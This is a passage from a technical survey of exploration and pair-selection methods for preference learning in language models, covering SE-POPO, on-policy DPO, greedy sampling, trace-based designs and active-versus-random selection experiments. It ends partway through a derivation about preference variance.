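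Several methods for language models, including XPO, apply this idea by adding a bonus to the likelihood. They look for a reward function that explains the labels well and also allows some policy to score highly. Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the bonus has to measure rewards relative to a reference set of responses. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that such methods can fail for exponentially many rounds.

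Their first example has three responses, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. The current policy writes both responses in each pair. The bonus measures rewards mainly relative to the best response. If the first pair doesn't include the best response, the most optimistic reward function gives it the lowest possible reward, because this makes the other two look as good as possible. The updated policy then almost never writes the best response, so no label corrects the mistake. With β = 0.1 and R = 1, the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying at least 0.5 below the best value of J for about 11,000 rounds.

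In the second example, a fixed initial model writes the second response. Its usual response has a reward of 0, while two rarer ones have rewards of R and R − 2. Both beat the usual response nearly every time, so the learner can't tell which is better. The proof guarantees a loss of only 0.01 with probability 1/64, but this loss can last for about e^R/2 rounds.

Li and Yan's solution is to compare a response from the latest policy with one from the previous policy, and to measure the bonus relative to the latest policy. Regret then grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or about T^0.52 for β = 0.1, and depends only polynomially on R. They proved this for a fixed set of responses without prompts.

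### SE-POPO: a comparison response that improves

Xie and colleagues, who developed XPO, conjectured in 2024 that the exponential dependence on R might be unavoidable. Chen and colleagues showed that it can be avoided with an algorithm called SE-POPO, which works as follows:

1. Use the initial model as the sampler, the policy that writes the second response.
2. Start a new policy from the initial model. In each of T rounds, compare one of its responses with one from the sampler.
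3. After each label, update the policy so that it fits the labels from this interval and has a high predicted chance of beating the sampler.
4. After T rounds, make the average of the T policies the new sampler.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been about R intervals. The last average is the final policy.

The bonus in step 3 favors a high chance of winning instead of a high reward. Raising an estimated gap from 0 to 1 increases the chance of winning by 23 percentage points, while raising it from 9 to 10 increases it by less than 0.01 percentage points. Exaggerating a gap that is already large therefore adds almost nothing to the bonus.

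Within one interval, the policy's chance of beating the sampler approaches that of the best policy, at a rate that doesn't depend on R. To turn this into a statement about rewards, Chen and colleagues proved that if a response y is at most 1 unit better than the sampler's response y′, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R · [ P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ],

where y* is the best response to the prompt. The factor is 20R instead of e^R because the condition rules out the case where y and y* both beat y′ almost every time.

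The condition fails when the sampler is weak, but then the policy can improve easily. If the best response is 10 units better than the sampler's, it wins almost every comparison. A new response whose chance of winning is 20 percentage points lower still wins about 80% of the time, so it is about 1.4 units better than the sampler's. The proof relies on an improvement of one unit per interval, so the algorithm needs about R intervals. In the last interval, the sampler is usually within one unit of the best response.

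The number of comparisons needed for an average loss of ε is at most of order

d · R⁷ · log(N/δ) / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The growth is polynomial, but R⁷ is still large. Ignoring constants, it is smaller than e^(2R) only when R exceeds about 6.6. Including the factor of 20 from the inequality above, which becomes 400 after squaring, raises this point to about 11.6. The bound is therefore a better reason to change the sampler than to expect a particular saving at moderate values of R.

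The theorem also assumes that the probability of winning is linear in d known features, which is usually false under the Bradley–Terry model when the reward is linear in features. Chen and colleagues extend the result by replacing d with a general measure of complexity, but they don't calculate this measure for linear rewards, so the bound could still depend partly on R. The theorem requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, while their experiments keep it at 0.1.

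A follow-up method, DEPO, gives a larger optimism bonus to pairs that past comparisons cover poorly. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure coverage with the same uncertainty score as the designs for linear rewards. Their confidence intervals contain the reciprocal of the smallest label information, which is about 22,000 if reward gaps can reach 10. The theoretical bonus therefore includes the exponential factor again. In practice, they scale the bonus by the typical uncertainty of past pairs instead.

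### What the SE-POPO experiments test

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, using a reward model to provide the labels. They compared SE-POPO with XPO and with iterative DPO, which has no bonus. The same reward model judged the results in the first two columns below. The third column gives scores from a public benchmark that uses a different judge and corrects for length.

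| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% | 2,358 |

SE-POPO comes first in every comparison, but its lead over DPO is only about one percentage point when the judge is the same as in training. Its lead on AlpacaEval is larger but less reliable, because Chen and colleagues used performance on that benchmark to choose the strength of SE-POPO's bonus, and iterative DPO has no bonus to tune.

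These runs also don't test the idea behind the bound. In all three methods, the current policy generated both responses, so no sampler stayed fixed for an interval. The methods differed only in the bonus, which was zero in the third iteration for both XPO and SE-POPO.

A separate experiment with iterative DPO did vary the second response. When the current policy wrote both responses, the average reward rose from −3.35 after the second iteration to −0.02 after the third. When the initial model wrote the second response, it rose only from −4.09 to −2.63. (The paper's table appears to swap the two final values, since as printed they contradict the text and the main results.) The win rates against the initial model were much closer, at 91.2% and 89.4%. This fits the explanation that a policy trained on comparisons with a weak model learns to beat that model but learns little about how to improve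 further.

### How one batch improves the next

Iterative DPO already draws both responses from the current policy and has no bonus. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked why this simple method, which they call on-policy DPO, works so well. In their version, each iteration fits the policy only to the latest batch of n pairs.

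They consider linear softmax policies, which have the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(θ·φ(x, y)).

The initial model has θ = 0, and the target is the policy that maximises J, with weights θ*. Coverage C(s) describes how well a policy whose weights are a distance s from θ* samples the feature differences that matter for the target. If C is 100, the variance of the target policy's responses in some feature direction can be up to 100 times that policy's variance. C is 1 at the target and at most e^(2s) elsewhere.

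With high probability, the distance after the next batch satisfies

(next distance)² ≤ a · C(current distance),

where a is proportional to 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor. A batch that moves the policy closer to the target lowers C, which makes the next batch more informative. The table follows this formula from an initial distance of 5 with C(s) = e^(2s), for a batch just large enough to halve the distance at first.

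| Iteration | Distance before | C | Guaranteed distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,000 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 148 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 1.04 | 0.017 |

If the initial model had written the responses in all four batches, the same formula would guarantee a distance of 1.25. Reaching 0.017 that way would take about 21,000 batches. However, the method needs a minimum batch size. With batches a quarter of the size, the guaranteed distance after the first iteration would still be 5, so the process would never start.

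Kim and colleagues proved that above this threshold, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration until it reaches a floor proportional to 1/√n. This is the exponential convergence in the paper's abstract, and it is exponential in the number of iterations, not the number of labels.

They also proved a lower bound for methods that only see pairs from the initial model. If S is the initial distance, no such method can guarantee an error below order √(C(S)/n) from n labels on every problem, apart from factors that depend on the number of features. These methods therefore need about C(S)/ε² labels to guarantee an error of ε, while on-policy DPO needs about the larger of S²/ε² and C(S)·log(S/ε). With S = 5, C(S) = 22,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 2.2 million labels compared with 86,000, ignoring constants. The proof uses an initial model that rarely writes some of the target's common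 responses, so the difference may be much smaller for a good initial model.

The result has two further limitations. First, the target policy's responses must vary in every feature direction; otherwise, even samples from a perfect policy would give no information about some weights. Second, the constant a contains the factor e^(4βS), which is the same e^(2R) as before, since reward gaps can be as large as 2βS. Kim and colleagues remove this factor from their main comparison by assuming that β is about 1/S, which keeps gaps within about 2. Their theorem therefore shows how on-policy sampling helps when good responses are rare, but not how to avoid uninformative labels when gaps are large.

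### Batch sizes and a fixed supplement

Kim and colleagues also suggest collecting larger batches of labels at the start and end of training than in the middle, because the batch needed to halve the distance is proportional to C(s)/s². In the example above, compared with halving the distance from 1.25, halving it from 5 takes 113 times as many labels because coverage is poor at first. Halving it from 0.08 takes about 25 times as many because high precision requires many labels even with good coverage.

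They also propose replacing half of the on-policy pairs with pairs from a sampling design that the collector computes before training. For each prompt, this design spreads the samples across responses so that none has too high an uncertainty score relative to the others. A second G-optimal design sets how often each prompt appears. With this mixture, two iterations are enough, and the number of labels no longer depends on the initial model's coverage. But the collector has to solve a design problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which is impossible for ordinary text. The experiments don't include this design.

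In a test on summarising Reddit posts, Kim and colleagues compared five iterations of on-policy DPO with five passes over the first iteration's data. On-policy training kept improving, while training on the first iteration's data stopped improving after one pass and then got worse. But on-policy training also used five times as many labels, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of better responses from that of more data.

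A test on general chat has the same problem. On-policy DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 32.0% to 39.8% after one iteration, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three, with new labels at each iteration. Three passes over a fixed dataset reached 41.3%, higher than one on-policy iteration.

### Greedy sampling

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a method needs neither a bonus nor a changing comparison response when rewards lie between 0 and 1. After each label, the algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood and switches to the policy that maximises J for that estimate. It then compares a response from this policy with one from the initial model. "Greedy" means that the algorithm doesn't adjust the estimate for uncertainty. The policy still draws its responses at random.

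The regret, measured by J, is at most of order

e^(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ),

where d measures the complexity of the reward functions. It grows with log T instead of √T because of the penalty for moving away from the initial model. Without the penalty, a tiny error in the reward can switch the best policy from one response to another. With it, the policy changes smoothly, and the loss is at most 1/β times an average squared error in the reward. Squared errors shrink roughly as 1/t after t rounds, and adding them up gives log T.

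The penalty also explains why exploration can rely on samples from the initial model. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, an optimal policy makes any response at most e^(1/β) times as likely as it is under the initial model. The initial model can therefore already produce every response that an optimal policy would, although possibly very rarely.

The drawback is the factor e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 but 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, ignoring other factors, the bound falls below √T only after about 340 billion rounds. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor is necessary. Their simulations had six possible responses and used β = 1, where the factor hardly matters. In these simulations, greedy sampling learned about as fast as optimistic methods but ended with slightly higher regret.

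This result is consistent with the warning about weak comparison responses. If rewards differ by at most 1, a label on even the most one-sided comparison carries 79% as much information as a label on a tie. With a reward range of 10 and β = 0.1, the corresponding limit on how many times more likely a response can become is e^100, which would be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

### When the three recommendations differ

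The current policy always generates the first response in a pair. The methods differ in where the second response comes from and in what their bounds leave unsolved.

| Method | Second response | Bonus | Remaining exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-POPO | Sampler replaced about R times | Yes | None in R, if win probabilities are linear |
| On-policy DPO | Current policy | No | In the reward range, and possibly in the first batch's coverage |
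| Greedy sampling | Initial model | No | In 1/β |

All three start by comparing responses from the initial model and differ only after the first update. If the initial model is good and rewards span only about one unit, the choice among them makes little difference to how informative each label is. Greedy sampling is then attractive because it is simple, and neither the theory nor the simulations strongly support adding a bonus.

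If training produces responses that nearly always beat the initial model's, SE-POPO and on-policy DPO both recommend comparing them with better responses than the initial model's. This is the clearest case in which analysing the exponential factor changes which comparisons to collect. Chen and colleagues' experiment with different second responses also supports this recommendation. The evidence for adding a bonus is weaker.

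If good responses are very rare under the initial model, the theory of on-policy DPO requires a large first batch. A bonus could help the policy find good responses sooner, but Li and Yan's first example shows that a badly designed one can make the policy avoid the best response.

SE-POPO and on-policy DPO can also differ late in training. A policy that has become very consistent may generate two almost identical responses, and a near-tie between responses with almost the same features provides little information about the weights. A slightly older policy may then be a better source for the second response. Even at a gap of 2, a label has 42% of the label information of a tie, so a modest difference in quality is a small drawback if the responses differ more. Another option, which none of the three bounds covers, is to generate many pairs from the current policy and label only the most informative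 ones.

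## Choosing pairs for the quality of the final policy

A developer can generate many responses to each prompt and pay to label only some of the pairs. Han and colleagues worked out which pairs to choose when the goal is a good policy after DPO rather than an accurate reward. They studied the first round of data collection, in which the initial model writes all the responses and the developer chooses all the pairs to label before seeing any labels. With eight responses to each of 175 prompts, there are 4,900 possible pairs, and a budget of 175 labels covers 3.6% of them.

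### From parameter error to a worse policy

The objective J, the average reward minus β times the divergence from the initial model π₀, is highest for the policy π* that multiplies each initial probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Solving this relation for r and substituting into J gives an exact formula for what any other policy π loses:

J(π*) − J(π) = β · E[ KL(π ‖ π*) ], averaged over prompts.

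The loss therefore depends only on how far the policy's response probabilities are from the best ones. For a linear softmax policy, these probabilities are proportional to e^(θ·φ(x, y)). If training misses the best weights θ* by a small vector v, the loss is about

(β/2) · vᵀFv,

where F is the covariance matrix of the features among π*'s responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. An error in a weight is costly if the best policy's responses vary a lot in that feature, and free if they never vary in it.

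The labels determine how large v is. Changing the weights by v changes the reward gap that DPO assigns to a pair by g·v, where g = β(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)). Let Σ_D be the average of ggᵀ over the pairs in sampling design D. If all pairs are near-ties, each label has label information 1/4, and for large n the covariance matrix of v is about 4Σ_D⁻¹/n. Combining the two formulas gives

expected loss ≈ (2β/n) · tr(FΣ_D⁻¹).

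Only the trace depends on the chosen pairs, so the collector should minimize it. Σ_D measures the information the labels provide about the reward, and F measures the information about the reward needed to find a good policy.

### How closely the bounds match

Han and colleagues prove bounds of this form for nonlinear policies too. Once n is large enough, the loss is at most C/n times the trace with probability at least 1 − δ. If θ* is drawn from a smooth prior, every estimator has an average loss of at least β/(2n) times the average trace. Both bounds shrink as 1/n instead of 1/√n because the loss is quadratic in v.

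The upper and lower bounds depend on the trace in the same way, but their constants differ greatly. C grows with 1/δ and with the number of directions in which the pairs differ. For a linear policy with 10 directions and reward gaps within 2, the upper bound on the average loss is at least 450 times the lower bound, so the bounds alone can't show that a design with half the trace gives a better policy. The large-sample formula can show this as long as the pairs are near-ties.

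Like the other designs fixed in advance, the criterion does not account for label information, because the collector has no estimate of the gaps before collecting the first label.

### Why the policy changes the allocation

F is half the average of zzᵀ over pairs of responses drawn independently from the best policy, where z is the difference between their features. The trace is therefore proportional to the average uncertainty score of such pairs. G-optimal design limits the largest score in the pool, D-optimal design shrinks the volume of plausible weights, and E-optimal design reduces uncertainty in the worst-covered direction. None of these three criteria depends on how often the policy uses each direction.

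Suppose half of the best policy's responses have one feature and 1% have another, independently of the first. The variances are 0.25 and about 0.01. The candidate pairs are near-ties that differ by one unit of a single feature. If shares s₁ and s₂ of the labels go to the two kinds of pair, the trace is proportional to

0.25/s₁ + 0.01/s₂.

The best share of labels for each feature is proportional to the square root of its variance. These square roots are 0.5 and 0.1, so 83% of the labels go to the first feature. The table shows the results for 10,000 labels and β = 0.1.

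| Design | Split of labels | Standard error, first reward weight | Standard error, second reward weight | Expected loss in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-, D- or E-optimal | 50–50 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.00104 |
| Random, from a 90–10 pool | 90–10 | 0.021 | 0.063 | 0.00076 |
| Trace criterion | 83–17 | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.00072 |

To reach the same loss, the trace criterion needs 31% fewer labels than the even split. It needs only 5% fewer than random sampling, because this pool already contains few pairs that differ in the rare feature.

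The analysis changes which comparisons to collect because it bounds a different quantity, the loss of the final policy, not because it has a smaller constant. The same square-root rule gave the 75–25 split that minimised average variance over the pool of length and accuracy pairs, but here the average is over the best policy's own responses.

### Replacing the best policy with the initial one

The collector doesn't know the best policy, so Han and colleagues calculate F for the initial model instead:

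1. Generate several responses to each prompt and use the model's hidden state at the last token as the features of each response.
2. Fit a linear function of these features to the model's log-probabilities. This gives approximate initial weights θ₀.
3. Calculate the covariance of the features within each prompt under θ₀, and average over prompts to estimate F.
4. Find the label shares that minimise the trace, using the Frank–Wolfe algorithm and a small constant that keeps Σ_D invertible.
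5. Draw pairs according to these shares, label them and run DPO.

This design is provably nearly optimal if θ₀ is close enough to θ*. In that case, the trace is at most a bounded factor times its minimum, and the factor approaches 1 as θ₀ approaches θ*.

Training can easily move the policy too far for a split calculated from the initial model to stay close to optimal. Suppose 1% of the initial model's responses have the second feature, and the feature adds 0.5 to the reward. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the feature by e⁵, or 148, so about 60% of its responses have it. The variance of the second feature rises from 0.01 to 0.24, and an even split is now almost optimal. The 83–17 split calculated from the initial model would need about 78% more labels than the even split to reach the same loss. A collector who can label in two rounds could avoid most of these extra labels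 by recalculating F after the first round.

### Synthetic tests

The first simulation had a fixed set of responses with a separate score for each, rewards that were close together, and an initial policy that strongly favoured some responses. Han and colleagues compared the design based on the true best policy, the practical version based on θ₀, uniform sampling over all pairs, and sampling in proportion to the initial policy's probabilities. The two designs performed almost identically and had much smaller losses than either sampling method. Uniform sampling improved with more labels, but sampling from the initial policy did poorly and improved little. A second simulation with prompts and features gave similar results.

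Sampling from the initial policy did worse than the criterion predicts. With a single prompt and a separate score for each response, uniform sampling has the same trace as drawing pairs in proportion to the product of the two responses' probabilities under the best policy. When rewards are close together and β is not too small, the initial policy is similar to the best one, so sampling from it should do about as well as uniform sampling in large samples.

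Small samples are a likely explanation. A response with a probability of 0.1% gets few labels, so its reward may be overestimated by 0.5. At β = 0.1, the trained policy would then choose it about 13% of the time. The formula with F gives little weight to errors about rare responses, but it is accurate only while the errors are small compared with β.

A third test compared the practical design with two earlier methods, using 200 prompts with 16 responses each and 12 features. The practical design's loss was 4% to 44% lower than that of Dope, Mukherjee and colleagues' D-optimal method, depending on the budget. This comparison is the most direct test of weighting directions by the policy. The practical design's loss was also 58% to 61% lower than that of a single-batch version of ActiveDPO, which selects pairs using the reward implied by the language model. The results cover five generated problems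 with 20 repetitions each.

### Tests on film reviews and dialogue

In their first language model test, Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on IMDb film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They tested the choice of prompts and the choice of responses separately, using 175 labels each time. In one test, they used the design to choose 175 of 1,000 prompts with two responses each, and the baseline used the first 175 prompts. In the other, they used it to choose one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts, and the baseline used the first two responses. Across seven values of β, training on the selected pairs gave consistently higher rewards than the baselines for a given divergence from the initial model. The results are averages over 30 runs for choosing prompts and 80 for choosing responses, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain them.

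The second test used Pythia-2.8B and 160,800 existing comparisons from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. The researchers reduced the features to 128 dimensions and selected 50% or 60% of the pairs (80,400 or 96,480). GPT-4.1 then judged the trained model's answers to 500 test prompts against the preferred responses in the dataset. The selected pairs gave a higher win rate than the baseline at both budgets and all three sampling temperatures. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points.

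This is weaker evidence for the design than the IMDb test. The baseline was the first 80,400 or 96,480 pairs in the pool, which could have a different mix of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments from the rest unless the researchers shuffled the pool first. Also, the initial model had already trained on the preferred response from every pair, so the collector wasn't really starting without labels.

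The budget was also too large to test the selection rule well. With 128 features, some optimal design uses at most 8,256 different pairs, by the same counting argument that gives d(d + 1)/2 for D-optimal designs. Since the researchers selected each pair at most once, at least 72,144 of the 80,400 pairs had to come from outside that design. A budget of a few thousand labels would have tested the rule better.

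The two language model tests support choosing pairs by their features over taking arbitrary ones. But they don't show that weighting the features by the policy helped, because neither test included a D-optimal design.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that some policy in the class is exactly optimal. For a linear softmax policy, this requires log π₀ + r/β to be linear in the features, apart from a constant for each prompt. If the reward is linear in the features, the initial model's log-probabilities must therefore be linear in the same sense.

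For nonlinear policies, the policy class must also be smooth, and the expected DPO loss must have only one minimising parameter vector. ReLU units make the class non-smooth. Interchangeable hidden units generally create more than one minimiser, which was also a problem for Chen and colleagues' bound.

Another assumption is that the responses to each prompt differ in every direction that the full set of pairs can measure. The dialogue test is far from meeting this condition because it has 128 features but only two responses per prompt, which differ in only one direction. Even the synthetic test, with 16 responses per prompt, violates it, because the differences within a prompt cover only four of the eight measurable directions. The proofs seem to use the condition only to keep F invertible, so a weaker version that averages over prompts would probably be enough.

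The bound also requires a minimum number of labels. For a linear policy with 1,280 features, the size of GPT-2-large's hidden state, that minimum is at least 111,000 at δ = 5%. The IMDb test used 175 labels, so its good results don't confirm the theorem, but they show that the rule can work with far fewer labels than the theorem requires.

Finally, the design can only select pairs from responses the initial model has already written. If none of them is good, no selection of pairs will show what a good response looks like. PILAF, which Han and colleagues describe as the closest earlier work, instead changes how the model generates responses during iterative training.

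### Choosing a model for each prompt

A policy can also be a rule that sends each prompt to one of several language models. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, first sample pairs of models uniformly for a short phase, then sample each pair with probability proportional to its estimated label information, p(1 − p). They prove upper and lower bounds on the final routing rule's loss that both shrink as 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons. In simulations and on three datasets of model comparisons, their method needed fewer labels than uniform sampling to find the best models.

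This sampling rule doesn't account for which models the policy will use. Suppose three models have scores of 2, 0 and −0.1 on some kind of prompt. The rule of Roy and colleagues assigns 55% of the labels to comparing the two worse models, because they are nearly tied. If the routing policy almost always uses the best model and uses the other two equally rarely, the trace criterion assigns that pair only about 15%. The rule accounts for how informative each label is, while the trace criterion accounts for how often the policy uses each model. A design could combine the two by including p(1 − p) in Σ_D once early labels provide an estimate of p.

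### When the reward has to work elsewhere

Weighting directions by one policy makes sense only if that policy is all the developer needs. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, argue instead for a reward that is accurate for every action in every state. Such a reward can train a new agent or remain useful if the environment changes, while a reward that is accurate only in states the current policy visits may fail at both. They say learning such a fully accurate reward tends to require more queries than finding a good policy.

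Suppose first that annotators never make mistakes and that one stage of a task has 100 combinations of state and action. Choosing all the comparisons in advance requires 4,950 of them in the worst case, one for each pair, while using earlier answers to choose later comparisons requires on the order of 660, as in sorting a list. Leaving out a single necessary comparison can cause an error as large as the whole range of rewards, because the order of two combinations that are neighbouring in the ranking remains unknown.

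With Bradley–Terry labels, Drago and colleagues first find a suitable ordering of the items by reward, then compare each item with the next. Their bound on the number of labels is proportional to 1/V², where V is the smallest label information of any pair in this chain. The bound is therefore much lower when the paired items have nearly equal rewards. Drago and colleagues consider this strong advantage for near-ties a possible limitation of the Bradley–Terry model for this purpose.

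Part of this preference comes from the proof, which, like Zhu and colleagues', doesn't account for how little labels vary when one option usually wins. At a gap of 2, the bound requires 5.7 times as many labels as at a tie, while the large-sample calculation gives 2.4 times. A chain also minimises the number of different questions rather than the number of labels. For any long list of near-ties, comparing all pairs would take far fewer labels to reach the same total error.

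Their simulations produced good policies even when the permitted reward error was large. In problems with three states, three actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy earned an average of 3.576 over five steps. The learned policy earned the same with the permitted error set to 0.01, and 3.572 with it set to 7.5, which guarantees nothing for rewards in this range. The formula for the main phase calls for several hundred thousand times fewer labels at the looser setting. But the actual reward errors were much smaller than the permitted ones, so the comparison is better evidence of how cautious the formula is than of how inaccurate a reward can safely be.

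In the earlier example with two features, an even split needs 44% more labels than the trace criterion's 83–17 split to reach the same loss if the policy stays as expected. But suppose the developer later uses the learned reward for a policy that has the second feature in half of its responses and the first in 1%. The 83–17 split would then have needed 2.9 times as many labels as the even split. An even split can therefore be a reasonable precaution for a developer who plans to reuse the reward.

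## A test on language models in which random selection was hard to beat

In the film review and dialogue tests, selected pairs gave better policies than arbitrary ones, but both tests selected from a fixed set of responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection in online DPO, where the current policy generates new responses throughout training, and found no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random.

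### The selection rule

The rule comes from Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. Oh and colleagues apply it in two stages:

1. Generate M responses to each prompt in a candidate pool and estimate the policy's entropy as −(1/M) Σ log π(yₘ | x). Keep the prompts with the highest entropy.
2. For pairs of responses to these prompts, calculate the implicit reward gap |r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)|, where r̂ = β·log(π/π₀). Label the pairs with the largest gaps.

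The first stage finds prompts that the model might answer in many ways. It also favours prompts with long answers, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. The second stage uses DPO's estimate of the reward to find the pairs whose order the model predicts most confidently.

Muldrew and colleagues wanted to find confident predictions that are wrong. DPO scales the update from each label by the probability that the model gave to the opposite outcome. At a predicted gap of 5, this factor is 0.993 if the label contradicts the model but only 0.007 if it agrees. At a tie it is always 0.5. If the model's predictions are well calibrated, the average squared factor is

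p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

which is the label information again, and is largest for ties. Very confident predictions have to be wrong more than a quarter of the time to give larger squared updates on average.

In their own tests, with models of about 0.8 billion parameters, choosing pairs by the gap alone raised the average win rate over nine runs from 76% to 82% on film reviews at 256 labels, and from 56% to 60% on summaries of Reddit posts at 512 labels. Selection made no difference in the first batch of 128, when the model had not yet learned anything about the labeller's preferences.

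### Win rates

Oh and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The judges were three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and three models from the GPT-5 family. In each setting, the same judge labelled the pairs and then measured how often the trained model beat its initial version. Both selection methods had three runs per setting and the same label budget, about 10,000 labels per run according to the training settings.

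Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of prompts, model and judge. The table shows five of them, with standard deviations across runs.

| Prompts | Model | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 92.5% ± 2.7 | 72.0% ± 1.9 |
| Helpfulness | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 62.3% ± 1.3 | 64.3% ± 2.3 |
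| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% ± 0.1 | 49.0% ± 0.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 42.6% ± 22.4 | 61.5% ± 7.0 |

With judges from the GPT-5 family, random selection won all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 percentage points. On UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B trained with active selection beat its initial version only 49% to 52% of the time, so it had barely improved by these judges' ratings.

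Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models learn so much in pretraining that nearly any pair of their current responses is informative. This fits the theory of on-policy DPO, in which better responses improve the coverage of the next batch. It would explain why selection didn't help, but not why selection sometimes did much worse. One possible reason is that most labels matched the model's confident predictions and so caused only tiny updates.

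### Protection against collapse

Oh and colleagues also measured the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The clearest result in favour of active selection came from Gemma-2B on harmlessness prompts. With Beaver as the judge, accuracy changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 points under random selection and by +0.06 ± 0.36 under active selection. With DeBERTa, the changes were −12.35 ± 14.08 and −0.39 ± 0.84.

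The average is misleading because the three runs varied so much. A mean of −9.55 with a standard deviation of 15.90 is consistent with one run that lost about 28 points and two that barely changed. If one of six runs collapses for reasons unrelated to selection, there is a 50% chance that it is a random-selection run.

The other settings provide only a little more evidence. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six settings under random selection and in three under active selection. In five settings, only one method had a drop this large, random selection in four and active selection in one. Five tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly 38% of the time. The setting where only active selection had such a drop was Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with DeBERTa, where accuracy changed by −9.42 ± 18.90 under active selection and by +1.11 ± 0.57 under random selection.

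Active selection led by more than two points in win rate only in the six settings where random selection lost more than 9 points. Those leads therefore probably come from avoiding collapses rather than from learning more from each label. A developer could also catch a collapse by checking the responses during training. In one example with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to none by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70%. A win rate from a judge that prefers empty responses is weak evidence about which selection method is better.

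### Whose reward gap should be large?

Choosing the pairs with the largest implicit gaps is close to the reverse of Zhao and Jun's rule, which selects pairs whose order is still uncertain. The largest-gap rule also uses no information matrix, so it can select a batch of pairs that all differ in the same feature. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid this by treating the last layer of the network as linear and using D-optimal design. Oh and colleagues cite that method but tested only one active rule, so their results are good evidence against a common heuristic but weak evidence against designs derived from error bounds.

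The labels also came from models instead of people. A reward model gives the same label every time it scores the same pair, even if the two scores are nearly equal. The theory of near-ties assumes that labels on such pairs are close to coin flips, so these experiments could not test it properly.

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), Yang, Cui and colleagues compared large and small implicit gaps directly. They first trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 10,000 pairs, then generated eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. For each prompt, choosing the pair with the smallest gap worked better than choosing a pair at random, and choosing the pair with the largest gap worked worse. The three methods ranked the same when they were used to select among prompts. The model's predictions matched the labels on only 61% to 63% of the largest-gap pairs, so many labels did contradict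 it, but training on those pairs still gave worse results.

Large gaps may be more useful when someone other than the policy measures them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, score each pair by

(gap according to a reward model) − (gap according to the policy).

A high score means that the reward model rates the two responses clearly differently and the policy has not yet learned that difference. On AlpacaEval 2.0, two language models trained on the highest-scoring 40% of pairs beat the same models trained on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points. However, a reward model must evaluate every pair to compute the scores, so this method saves training time but not labels.

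### Preference variance

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) also favors large gaps, but it selects prompts instead of pairs. A prompt's preference variance, PVar, is the variance of p over random pairs of the policy's responses, where p is the probability of preferring the first response. "Are you an AI assistant?" gets similar answers, so its PVar is near zero. A question about hacking a computer might get refusals half the time and instructions the other half. If the reward gap between the two kinds of answer is 5, PVar is 0.12.

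Since the order of the two responses is arbitrary, p averages to 1/2, and therefore

PVar = 1/4 − average of p(1 − p).

Choosing the prompts with the highest preference variance thus means choosing those with the lowest average label information.

The justification is a bound on how much a prompt can change the model. Guo and colleagues state that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most

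C · PVar^(1/3),

where C depends on β, the response length and the network, and PVar uses the policy's implicit rewards. This can't be right for DPO with real labels. At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero, so PVar is zero and the bound would mean that training never begins. The proof draws the winner and the loser at random from the policy, without letting the labels decide which is which.

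The selection rule has a better justification than this theorem. If the labels follow true preference probabilities p*, the average gradient at the start of training is

−β · E[ (p* − 1/2) · (∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)) ].

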